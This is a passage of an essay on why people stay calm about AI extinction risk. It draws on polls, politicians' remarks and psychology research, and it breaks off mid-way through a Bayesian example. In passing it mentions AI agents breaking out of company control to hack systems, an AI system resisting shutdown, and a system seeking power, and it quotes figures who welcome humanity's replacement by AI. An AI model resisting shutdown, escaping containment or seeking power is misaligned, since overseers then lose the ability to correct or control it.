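President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax. In September 2026, however, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. If the danger were a hoax, AI would need no guardrail, so the remark makes more sense as a claim that he could handle whatever went wrong, although he may simply have been boasting.

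On 19 September, Trump announced that he intended to create an AI force, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. The Associated Press reported that ten days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and that he also vowed never to "stifle" AI. These actions suggest that he thinks AI needs some management, but they don't show how likely he thinks extinction is. He has some reason to put speed first, since Public First found that nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

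Other politicians are openly alarmed. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal, as did 63% of Republicans, according to Common Dreams. Politicians who ignore the danger therefore can't easily blame public opposition for their inaction.

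Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued the same month that if the people who develop the technology are clear about it, politicians should be too. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that she invited the leading AI companies to discuss how the European Union could support their efforts to control the pace. Meanwhile, the EU was preparing to spend billions of euros on computing power to catch up. A government can consistently do both if it thinks Europe needs its own AI industry to have any influence over safety, though it may also just be responding to two groups of voters.

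Some American politicians have dismissed the danger for another reason. By late 2024, JD Vance and Ted Cruz had made versions of the argument that large companies promote fear of AI for their own benefit. This is a debunking argument, and the risk could be real whatever the companies' motives.

### Four reasons for not worrying

"It won't happen", "it is far off", "we can control it" and "other harms matter more" are separate claims, though they can all sound like the same reassurance. Evidence against one may have no effect on another.

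Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, came close to saying "it won't happen" in 2018, when he called the idea of an AI overlord that subjugates or kills everyone "overhyped". The quarter of AI Impacts' respondents who put the risk at 1% or less hold a similar view. Few researchers seem to hold it because they think powerful AI is impossible. In the Cybernews survey, only 3.9%, or four people, said that AGI could never be achieved, and 2.9% said that AI would never be able to improve itself with little human help. A researcher who thinks that AGI is possible but extinction very unlikely must reject a later step in the argument, such as the claim that a capable system would seek power.

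People who say "it is far off" may accept the whole argument. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He regards large language models as "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, recent progress is weak evidence of when dangerous AI will arrive. More than half of the Cybernews respondents also thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, though one can come at any time.

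Some forecasters also expect a long wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which draws on a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Experts' forecasts can also change quickly. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2061 when asked in 2016, by 2047 when asked in 2023 and by 2042 when asked in 2024.

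If the danger is far off, people have good reason to feel less urgency, but little reason to ignore it unless they could solve the problem quickly once it was close. Even 2050 is within the expected lifetime of most people now alive. Short-term reassurances also go out of date. Zuckerberg's claim about the next year's systems may have been correct, but it didn't cover later ones.

Nadella said in 2023 that he would be untroubled even if AGI came fast, so he must have expected it either to be harmless or to stay under control. Altman once argued on Fox News that society already manages institutions far more capable than any one person, so people would know how to deal with powerful AI as long as no person or company had vastly more power than the rest. Institutions are a reassuring comparison because they consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents and resign. An AI system that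 runs without people lacks those safeguards.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, but somebody would have to enforce that rule. The break-ins of 2026 show that companies sometimes fail to contain their current agents. They don't show whether better engineering could fix this before more capable systems exist.

People who are confident that AI will be controlled can also give a low estimate of the risk while believing that the present situation is dangerous. Suppose a researcher agrees with Williams that the risk is 70% without regulation or a slowdown. She thinks either would cut it to 2%, and is 95% sure that one of them will happen. Her overall estimate is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 2% = 5.4%, close to the 2023 median. A politician who cites this estimate as a reason to do nothing has misunderstood it, since it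 is low only because she expects regulation or a slowdown.

Huang told a New Yorker writer in 2023 that there were "so many other things to worry about", a version of the argument that other harms matter more. Many researchers rank the dangers that way. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, and 77% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Even so, nearly half of respondents were seriously concerned about this last scenario, which is the central step in the takeover argument.

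*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar mixture. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years. The five they judged most severe included false information and the concentration of power, but also dangerous AI capabilities and weapons. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so these numbers are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. They do show that experts can rank other harms highly and still worry about AI.

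### People who accept replacement by AI

A few people think AI may replace humanity but are calm because they do not regard this as a disaster. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". Richard Sutton told Price that there was nothing sacred about human beings, and compared creating AI to having children, whom parents wouldn't want to be able to switch off. He said if humanity were holding the universe back, its replacement would be "OK". Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, wants the field to aim for a "worthy successor" to humanity. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly argued at a party in 2015 that digital life was the next desirable step in cosmic evolution.

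Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Price that few people believe this, but that those who do hold very influential positions. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, gave a similar account to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. One person at a conference told Sun that he was more worried about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge. Sun didn't think this belief was common within the companies. Both accounts rest on private conversations, so the number of people who think this way is very uncertain.

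Landymore objects that these people treat humanity as expendable while giving it a special role as a stepping stone to something better. The objection fails against anyone who values all kinds of minds and gives humans no special role. A more serious problem is that the AI system taking over might not be a worthy successor. In the standard argument for expecting a takeover, nobody chose the system's goals, and it might have no experiences at all. Sutton's comparison with children assumes that the successor would resemble its parents in the ways that matter. Even if it did, the people alive at the time would presumably not have agreed to die for it.

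Sutton's statement is conditional, and he might agree that replacement by a mindless system would be a loss. A warning about extinction won't persuade someone who would welcome a worthy successor, but they might be persuaded by evidence that the successor would probably be unworthy.

Surveys about probability can't identify people with this view, since they could give the same high estimate as someone who is terrified. AI Impacts' 2023 survey contains a faint hint that such people exist. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%, according to the passage IFLScience quotes. Only 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from machines that surpass people. Some researchers may expect humans to lose power but not think that would be terrible, though differences between the questions could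 also explain the gap.

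## Why an unprecedented danger is hard to feel

People can underestimate the danger of extinction from AI without wanting to. Psychologists have found several systematic errors in how people judge risk, and most of them would make a disaster that has never happened seem less likely or less terrible than it is. The classic experiments used letters of the alphabet, drowning birds and pollution figures, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork. But the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people tend to fear new and catastrophic technologies most, which would predict alarm about AI.

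### Judging by examples

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people thought most of them were more common as the first. Words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K as the third letter, like "ask", and people took that ease as a sign that there were more of them. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic.

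People often judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can recall examples of it. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody remembers a human extinction. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence that a technology as new as advanced AI will be safe.

Online searches give a hint that examples matter for AI too. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched for "AI extinction" even during an international summit on AI safety in 2023. They saw a much bigger reaction in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. The boy's death apparently increased public interest in regulation more than the summit did. Availability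 would explain this, though his death was also more moving than a summit.

The film *The Day After* (1983) affected public opinion about nuclear weapons although no full nuclear war had ever taken place. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this apparent counterexample by pointing out that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and they suspect that films like *The Terminator* make an AI takeover seem like fiction.

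Availability can explain too much alarm about AI as well as too little. If people judge likelihood by how easily they can picture something, watching several films about an AI takeover should make one seem more likely than it is. So should spending years reading detailed scenarios of how AI might kill everyone.

Since the break-ins of summer 2026, people have had examples of AI agents hacking a company, but none of AI killing large numbers of people. In the ABC News poll that October, far more people saw a high risk of hacking by AI than of extinction. The availability heuristic would produce this difference, but so would sound reasoning, because something that has already happened is clearly possible.

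### Good feelings about a technology

Yudkowsky blamed the affect heuristic for his own early lack of anxiety about AI. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested this heuristic in 2000 by giving students short texts about technologies such as nuclear power. Students who read that a technology had high benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks, even when the text didn't mention risks, apparently because they had come to like the technology more.

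How dangerous a risk feels can also depend on how the number is presented. In a 1997 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 out of every 100, though the second is nearly twice as deadly. The usual explanation is that 1,286 people are easier to imagine than a percentage. Researchers almost always estimate AI extinction risk in percentages. A 5% chance of extinction might worry people more if it were described as one chance in 20 that they and everyone they know will die.

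Many people who build AI enjoy and admire it, so the affect heuristic could make them too calm. The heuristic is a poor explanation of the general public's calm, because it would lead people who dislike a technology to overestimate its dangers, and most Americans told Quinnipiac that they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

People can also like AI and fear it at the same time. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes that people's views depend on how close they are to AI, what they know about it, how the media present it, and whether they are thinking of a specific application or AI in general. A radiologist could love the program that reads her scans but dread what the industry will build next. In the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, keen users in one group trusted AI more than average with tasks such as managing their money, but were also acutely worried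 about its risks, particularly to their own jobs.

### Distance from one's own life

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. In a 1998 study, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked students to describe everyday activities they would do either the next day or the next year. The students tended to describe the details of next-day activities and the general purpose of next-year ones. If AI extinction seems decades away, people may likewise think of it in general terms such as "loss of control", which frighten them less than imagining it happening on their own street.

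Extinction seems remote to many people. Two surveys from 2006 and 2009 found that a slight majority did not expect humanity ever to die out, and most of those who did expect it thought it was at least 500 years away.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a way to make remote problems feel closer. Their AI system, described in *The As-If Machine*, helps people write a story about their own lives under some future policy. The first experiment had 1,007 participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. Another group read an expert's story about science funding, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

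Writing the story made both problems feel closer than reading the expert's story did. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average writer felt closer to the problem than about 64% of the readers. Most of the difference was at the low end of the scale, where fewer writers than readers felt that the issue had almost nothing to do with them.

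Feeling closer had an uncertain effect on what people wanted the government to do. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the readers, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. Compared with the people who wrote about something unrelated, the effect on science funding could have been due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites, because they divide Americans less than science funding does. They also changed the policy questions between the two experiments, so the second set may have been better at detecting a change.

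Neither experiment was about AI extinction, which is harder to turn into a personal story because the main character's death ends it. The closest thing to a test of the method on AI is Meindertsma's attempt to picture the danger in his own life. This frightened him, although years of believing in the danger had not, so distance is a good explanation for his earlier calm.

### The number of deaths

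In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird covered in oil and decide what to pay by how that makes them feel.

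The experiment may exaggerate how little people care about numbers, because a household could hardly have offered $8,000 and nobody had to pay. Still, if people respond to human deaths in the same way, an AI catastrophe that killed eight billion people would feel only slightly worse than one that killed eight million.

Extinction also involves a loss that the number of deaths doesn't measure. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Their main experiments adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.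 Only 23% of the British sample and 19% of the American sample chose the last two.

With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts deaths will choose the first, so these people were paying attention to the numbers, unlike the people who put a price on saving the birds. Parfit chose the second because survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild and have descendants, whereas extinction would leave no future generations.

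Schubert and colleagues then changed the question to find out why so few people agreed with him. The percentages are the shares of people who chose the second difference.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
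| It kills people, but if anyone survives, humanity will have a long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

"The Psychology of Existential Risk" concludes that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term unless something draws their attention to it. The zebra and sterilization scenarios support the first part, because people more often chose the second difference, between a partial catastrophe and a total one, when fewer humans would suffer or die at once, though the American result for sterilization could have been chance. The reminder to consider the long term is weaker evidence for the second part, since some participants may have just gone along with it.

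Among 28 people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 24 chose the second difference without prompting. Part of the disagreement between campaigners and the public is therefore about values. Some philosophers think it would be a great loss if future people never existed, while others think nobody would be there to lose anything. People who hold the latter view haven't made an error, and they still have reason to worry about the deaths of eight billion people.

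In July 2022, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*) asked 185 Americans how likely human extinction from any cause was, and how likely it would have to be before they made preventing it the highest priority. The median participant put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for prevention to come first. With eight billion people, the expected toll would have to rise from 400 million deaths to 2.4 billion. In a Chinese sample, the medians were 15% and 40%.

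In their next experiment, they tried to make the scale of extinction obvious. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in the world would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a city of a million people. That group's median answer for the world was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. The comparison with a city evidently made the group more sensitive to the number of deaths. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and improving things like healthcare and education, the group gave extinction no more priority than the other half did.

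Scope insensitivity therefore seems to explain at most part of why people rank extinction below other problems. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these rankings may be fairly fixed. They also acknowledge that people may feel a stronger duty to those who are suffering now, or may doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk by much. Their participants were thinking about nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics as well as AI, so the results may not fully apply to AI.

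### Growth that speeds up

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold each year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. About two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of that. Trippenbach and colleagues cite later work that found the same error, called exponential growth bias, in highly educated people, even when they knew about the bias.

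AI researchers often measure progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI systems can complete. Suppose that AI systems can now complete one-hour tasks and that this length doubles every four months. After two years, it will have doubled six times and reached 64 hours, or eight eight-hour working days. Someone who sees the length rise by an hour in the first four months and expects the same increase every four months will predict only 7 hours, which is less than one working day. After three years, the length will be 512 hours, while that person will have predicted 10.

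A politician who made the second forecast might reasonably conclude there was plenty of time to regulate. Under exponential growth, most of the change comes at the end, so evidence that seems weak today may be followed by a dramatic result within a year or two. Even AI researchers may underestimate exponential growth. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys have twice brought forward the date by which they expect machines to surpass people at every task, but they may instead have been responding to new evidence or to the excitement around them.

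Real growth rarely stays exponential forever. Infections with a new virus stop doubling when too few people are left to infect, and AI progress could slow if companies run short of electricity, chips, data or money. A person who expects 7 hours because they think the doubling will stop has a reason for their estimate and may be right. Someone who extends the doubling for ten years without asking what could interrupt it may get an estimate that is far too high. Task length also doesn't measure whether a system would try to harm anyone, so exponential growth bias can explain why people think dangerous AI is far off, but not why they think advanced AI would be safe.

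### Why people fear some hazards more than others

All of these errors make calm easy to explain, but Slovic's research makes it puzzling. His *Perception of risk* (1987) summarises surveys in which members of the League of Women Voters, students and other groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League's members and the students both ranked nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings followed annual deaths fairly closely, whereas the public's depended on other things.

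Slovic described two main groups of characteristics. "Dread risk" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, and "unknown risk" covers those that seem new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power was near the extreme on both. Dread was by far the better predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

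Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives journalists a similar list and attributes widespread fear of new technologies to uncertainty. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) starts from the observation that the public often reacts strongly to hazards that experts consider minor.

Extinction from AI would be involuntary, uncontrollable, new and fatal to everyone. If dread works as it did for nuclear power, people should be terrified of it, possibly more than the risk warrants. Sceptics can therefore cite Slovic's research to argue that fear of AI might be the same reaction people once had to reactors. Experts could judge nuclear power by its record of deaths, but they cannot settle the question about AI this way, because extinction will have no record until it is too late to use one.

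#### Reconciling dread with calm

Part of the conflict disappears when researchers separate what people say when asked about a danger from how often they think about it unprompted. Slovic's participants responded to a list of hazards, and pollsters likewise bring up extinction themselves. Dread may shape the answers, while availability and distance determine how often people think about the subject on an ordinary day.

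This cannot be the whole explanation, because people rank extinction fairly low even when it is on the list. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans in March 2024 to rank eight issues by importance, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Yet in their earlier survey, 63% had agreed that it should be "the very highest priority" when the question mentioned no other issue.

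Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant who generally agrees with Slovic, tries to explain in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) why a danger can be both dreadful and neglected. He compares a hazard that kills 50 people a year across the country with one that has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 in the next decade. Both kill an average of 50 people a year (0.1 × 5,000 ÷ 10 = 50), but people will probably tolerate only the first.

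He thinks people find it hard to keep in mind that something is both terrible and unlikely, so they either focus on how terrible it is and overreact, or focus on how unlikely it is and dismiss it. A disaster larger than any they have heard of is especially easy to dismiss, because they round its probability down to zero. That may describe some people, but about three-quarters of the Americans in Coleman's surveys put the chance of extinction this century at 1% or more.

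Sandman also points out that a driver can wear a seat belt, slow down or stay off the road late at night, but has no comparable list of things to do about an AI takeover. People may therefore see the danger but feel neither able nor obliged to reduce it. Coleman and colleagues found some support for this when they asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far different groups could reduce the risk of extinction. People gave governments 5.8 and ordinary citizens 3.0. These ratings would explain why frightened people do nothing, but not why other people aren't frightened.

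People may also be judging a different kind of AI from the one the extinction argument is about. Most of them know AI as a chatbot that they chose to use, can close at any time and often find helpful. On Slovic's scales that makes it familiar, voluntary and controllable, and so not very frightening. A researcher could test this by asking one random group to rate "AI" and another to rate "AI systems more capable than any human", using Slovic's original questions. If the second group reported much more dread, then at least some of the public's calm would be about chatbots rather than the more capable systems.

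### What happens when people read about extinction

If availability and distance keep people calm, reading about AI extinction should make them less calm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news items about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing.

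The items about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. Participants read only a few headlines and answered immediately afterward, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts or what months of coverage would do.

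Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the accusation that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as bias and false information. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a result just short of significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

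The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but notes that institutions might still be. A government with one AI safety budget may have to choose between the two kinds of harm, even if its voters can worry about both.

Participants in the third experiment thought AI was less capable of causing catastrophic outcomes than of causing present harms, and that catastrophic outcomes were less likely within ten years. This may be an effect of availability, but the participants may also be right, because AI was already producing false information and biased decisions in 2024.

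When people rated how significant each outcome would be if it occurred, they gave catastrophic outcomes about the same score as present harms. They may have been insensitive to the number of deaths, or the scale may have been too narrow, since someone who has already given job losses an eight out of ten can rate the end of humanity only two points higher.

The Seismic Foundation's message test is the most direct evidence on which messages would make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each question showed four messages at random, and respondents picked the ones they found most and least compelling. Everybody answered 15 questions, so each person saw each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3).

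Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that this held in every group is slightly overstated.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score to exponential growth bias, the lack of any link to people's own lives and, most debatably, the avoidance of thoughts about death. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measured which messages people found compelling, not why. Respondents may have ranked extinction last because they couldn't feel the danger, or because they had considered it and thought it unlikely. They may also have found it frightening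 but seen no point in signing a petition about it.

The method also measures only relative strength, so a message that ranks last could still persuade many people if it were the only one they saw. With three messages per theme, a single bad one can greatly lower the theme's average, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health. Different sentences about extinction might have done better.

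The test also took place before the break-ins and public warnings of 2026. If extinction ranked low in 2025 because people had no example that brought it to mind, the same 18 messages might now rank differently. The ranking might be much the same if the reason was that people thought they could do nothing about it.

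## How wishes shape the weighing of evidence

Motivated reasoning starts from a preference about the answer, unlike the availability heuristic, which can mislead people who have no preference. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that people are more likely to believe what they want to believe, but only when they can find seemingly reasonable grounds for it. Nearly everyone would prefer AI not to kill them, so motivated reasoning is an obvious explanation of why many people are calm about extinction. This explanation is hard to test because someone who has weighed the evidence fairly and found it weak will also give a low estimate of the risk.

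### From a wish to a conclusion

Suppose a new father reads an article arguing that advanced AI may kill everyone, and hopes that it is wrong. On Kunda's account, he tries to be rational and to build a case against the article that would convince a neutral observer. He searches his memory for support and recalls the panic over the millennium bug, and a friend in software who laughed at the idea of an AI takeover. He doesn't recall the warnings about pandemics before 2020, because he isn't looking for them. He may combine what he finds into a new belief, for example that experts always exaggerate the dangers of computers. He also reads the article more critically than he would read a reassuring one. If his case seems strong enough, he concludes that the article is wrong and thinks he has been objective.

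A 1990 study by Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong provides the best evidence that people search their memories in a biased way. They led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked both groups to recall their own past behaviour. People who wanted to be introverts recalled more examples of introverted behaviour and recalled them faster.

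Kunda and a colleague also found that people hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard. Participants read about a study in which caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Those for whom the result was bad news, such as heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine sped up the disease, named fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones.

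Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that people also take longer to accept bad news. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes how they told people that a saliva test would detect a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some heard that the test strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer to accept the result. In another experiment, people read unflattering information about a student's intelligence, one card at a time. They turned over more cards if they liked the student than if they disliked him.

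A reader who dislikes the idea that AI is dangerous may likewise keep looking until he finds a rebuttal, then stop. An alarmed reader can do the same with an argument that AI is safe. But looking longer isn't always a sign of bias. Most people in the saliva experiment presumably felt healthy, so a result indicating illness was surprising and deserved a second look.

#### How far a wish can go

Wishes can shift beliefs but rarely overturn them. In the experiments on introversion, extraverts still described themselves as more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had learned to value. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read a study on whether it deterred crime. At first the study swayed both groups towards its conclusion. They began to disagree about its quality only after the researchers gave them criticisms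 of it. Kunda infers that people refute unwelcome evidence if they can and otherwise believe it.

People who can choose among many respectable arguments should therefore find it easiest to believe what they want. David Dunning and colleagues found that people were more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits such as sensitivity, which they could define to suit themselves, than on precise ones. Researchers disagree so widely about the risk of extinction from AI that a person can cite published experts for almost any answer, so Kunda's limit hardly constrains anyone. It would constrain people more if they had to predict something specific, such as whether an AI system would disable its own monitoring in a particular test.

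Having a personal stake can also make people more careful. When psychologists told students about a plan to raise tuition fees, those who expected to pay the higher fees were less persuaded by weak arguments for it than other students, but more persuaded by strong ones. Kunda notes that these students may still have been biased, since they might have found the strong arguments even stronger if they had liked the plan. Even so, people don't automatically dismiss an argument because its conclusion is frightening.

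People also reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgement to others. Philip Tetlock found that this helped only if they knew they would have to justify it before they saw the evidence. A minister who learns after a briefing on AI that she must defend her view in parliament may just look for ways to support the opinion she already has. Wanting to be accurate did little to reduce errors from the availability heuristic, probably because people didn't know a better method.

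Sometimes a wish changes how people feel about an outcome without changing how likely they think it is. In 1960 William McGuire persuaded people that certain events were more likely than they had thought, and they came to see those events as more desirable. Some people who welcome replacement by AI may do so because they first concluded that it was inevitable.

### Disliking the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution, which Troy Campbell says can be "more immediately threatening than the problem." *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this idea with three experiments and a correlational study. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, together with a proposed policy. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports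 that 22% of Republicans accepted at least that much warming when the policy was a carbon tax or another regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market and green technology. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

Liberals showed the same tendency about crime. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. A 2014 column in the Bangor Daily News, *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science*, describes a follow-up among Republicans only. Those most committed to free markets were especially likely to accept the American Lung Association's strong views on air pollution when the proposed policies were compatible with free markets.

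These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. Dividing them by party and policy left perhaps 30 or 40 Republicans reading each version about the climate. With 30 in each group, the 33-point difference has a margin of error of about 23 points, so the effect could be modest or very large. The column gives different percentages, 17% and 64%, but Duke's figures come from the university where the researchers worked. *Not My Pandemic* reports a similar result from a larger experiment with 438 Americans, in which conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the text emphasised government regulation.

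The most widely discussed remedies for AI extinction risk are regulation, a pause in development and an international treaty. If solution aversion applies to AI, people who distrust government should be the least willing to believe in the danger. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls seems to fit this prediction, but most Republicans in the Data for Progress poll supported Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligent AI, and people who support such a strict remedy have little reason to deny the problem to avoid it. Solution aversion may better explain the calm of committed libertarians, or of people whose own work a pause would stop.

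Liking a remedy can also make people more willing to believe in the problem. Someone who already wants governments to break up the large technology companies has a motive to believe that those companies endanger everyone. Campbell and Kay's theory applies to both the unworried and the alarmed, because the bias it describes depends on which policies a person likes.

### Optimism about one's own future

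In 1980 Neil Weinstein reported that students, on average, thought they were less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes such as an early heart attack, and more likely to have good things happen to them. Psychologists call this optimism bias, or unrealistic optimism. The students' estimates were unrealistic for the group as a whole, because the average student's risk cannot be below the group's average.

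Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that many such results could be statistical artefacts. Suppose 100 people know which 10 of them will develop a disease. A researcher asks each person to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). The 90 healthy people correctly answer −1, because their risk is 10 percentage points below the average. The other 10 are 90 points above it, but the highest answer they can give is +3. The group's mean is (90 × −1 + 10 × 3) ÷ 100 = −0.6, which looks optimistic although nobody has made a mistake.

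In 2011, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked people to estimate their chances of various misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse. This habit could keep someone calm through years of bad news about AI.

Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and colleagues replied in 2016 that this pattern was an artefact too, and found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments. Neil Garrett and Sharot then ran new tests and still found the bias. In 2022 Jason Burton, working with Harris, Shah and Hahn, found the same uneven pattern for neutral events, which gave people no reason for optimism. The method is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to frightening events.

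Even if optimism bias is real, Weinstein's version hardly applies to extinction, since nobody can be safer than average in a disaster that kills everyone. It could apply to earlier steps, such as an engineer's belief that her laboratory is less likely than its rivals to lose control of an AI system. Sharot's version could apply to extinction, but her participants were learning the rates of common misfortunes. No such rate exists for AI extinction, so a person who barely reacts to a new warning may doubt that it is informative.

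### Three readers of the same evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, a probability of 5% is written as 1 to 19. For each piece of evidence, a person estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not. They then multiply the old odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

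Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla all start out thinking there is a 5% chance that advanced AI is a serious danger to human survival. They then hear about an experiment in which an AI system resisted shutdown, a break-in by AI agents, and a warning from an engineer who has resigned. Anna thinks each of these is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. She also treats them as independent, meaning that if she knew whether the danger was real, learning about one wouldn't help her predict the others. She therefore multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 19 by 4 × 4 × 4, which gives 64 to 19, a probability of about 77%.

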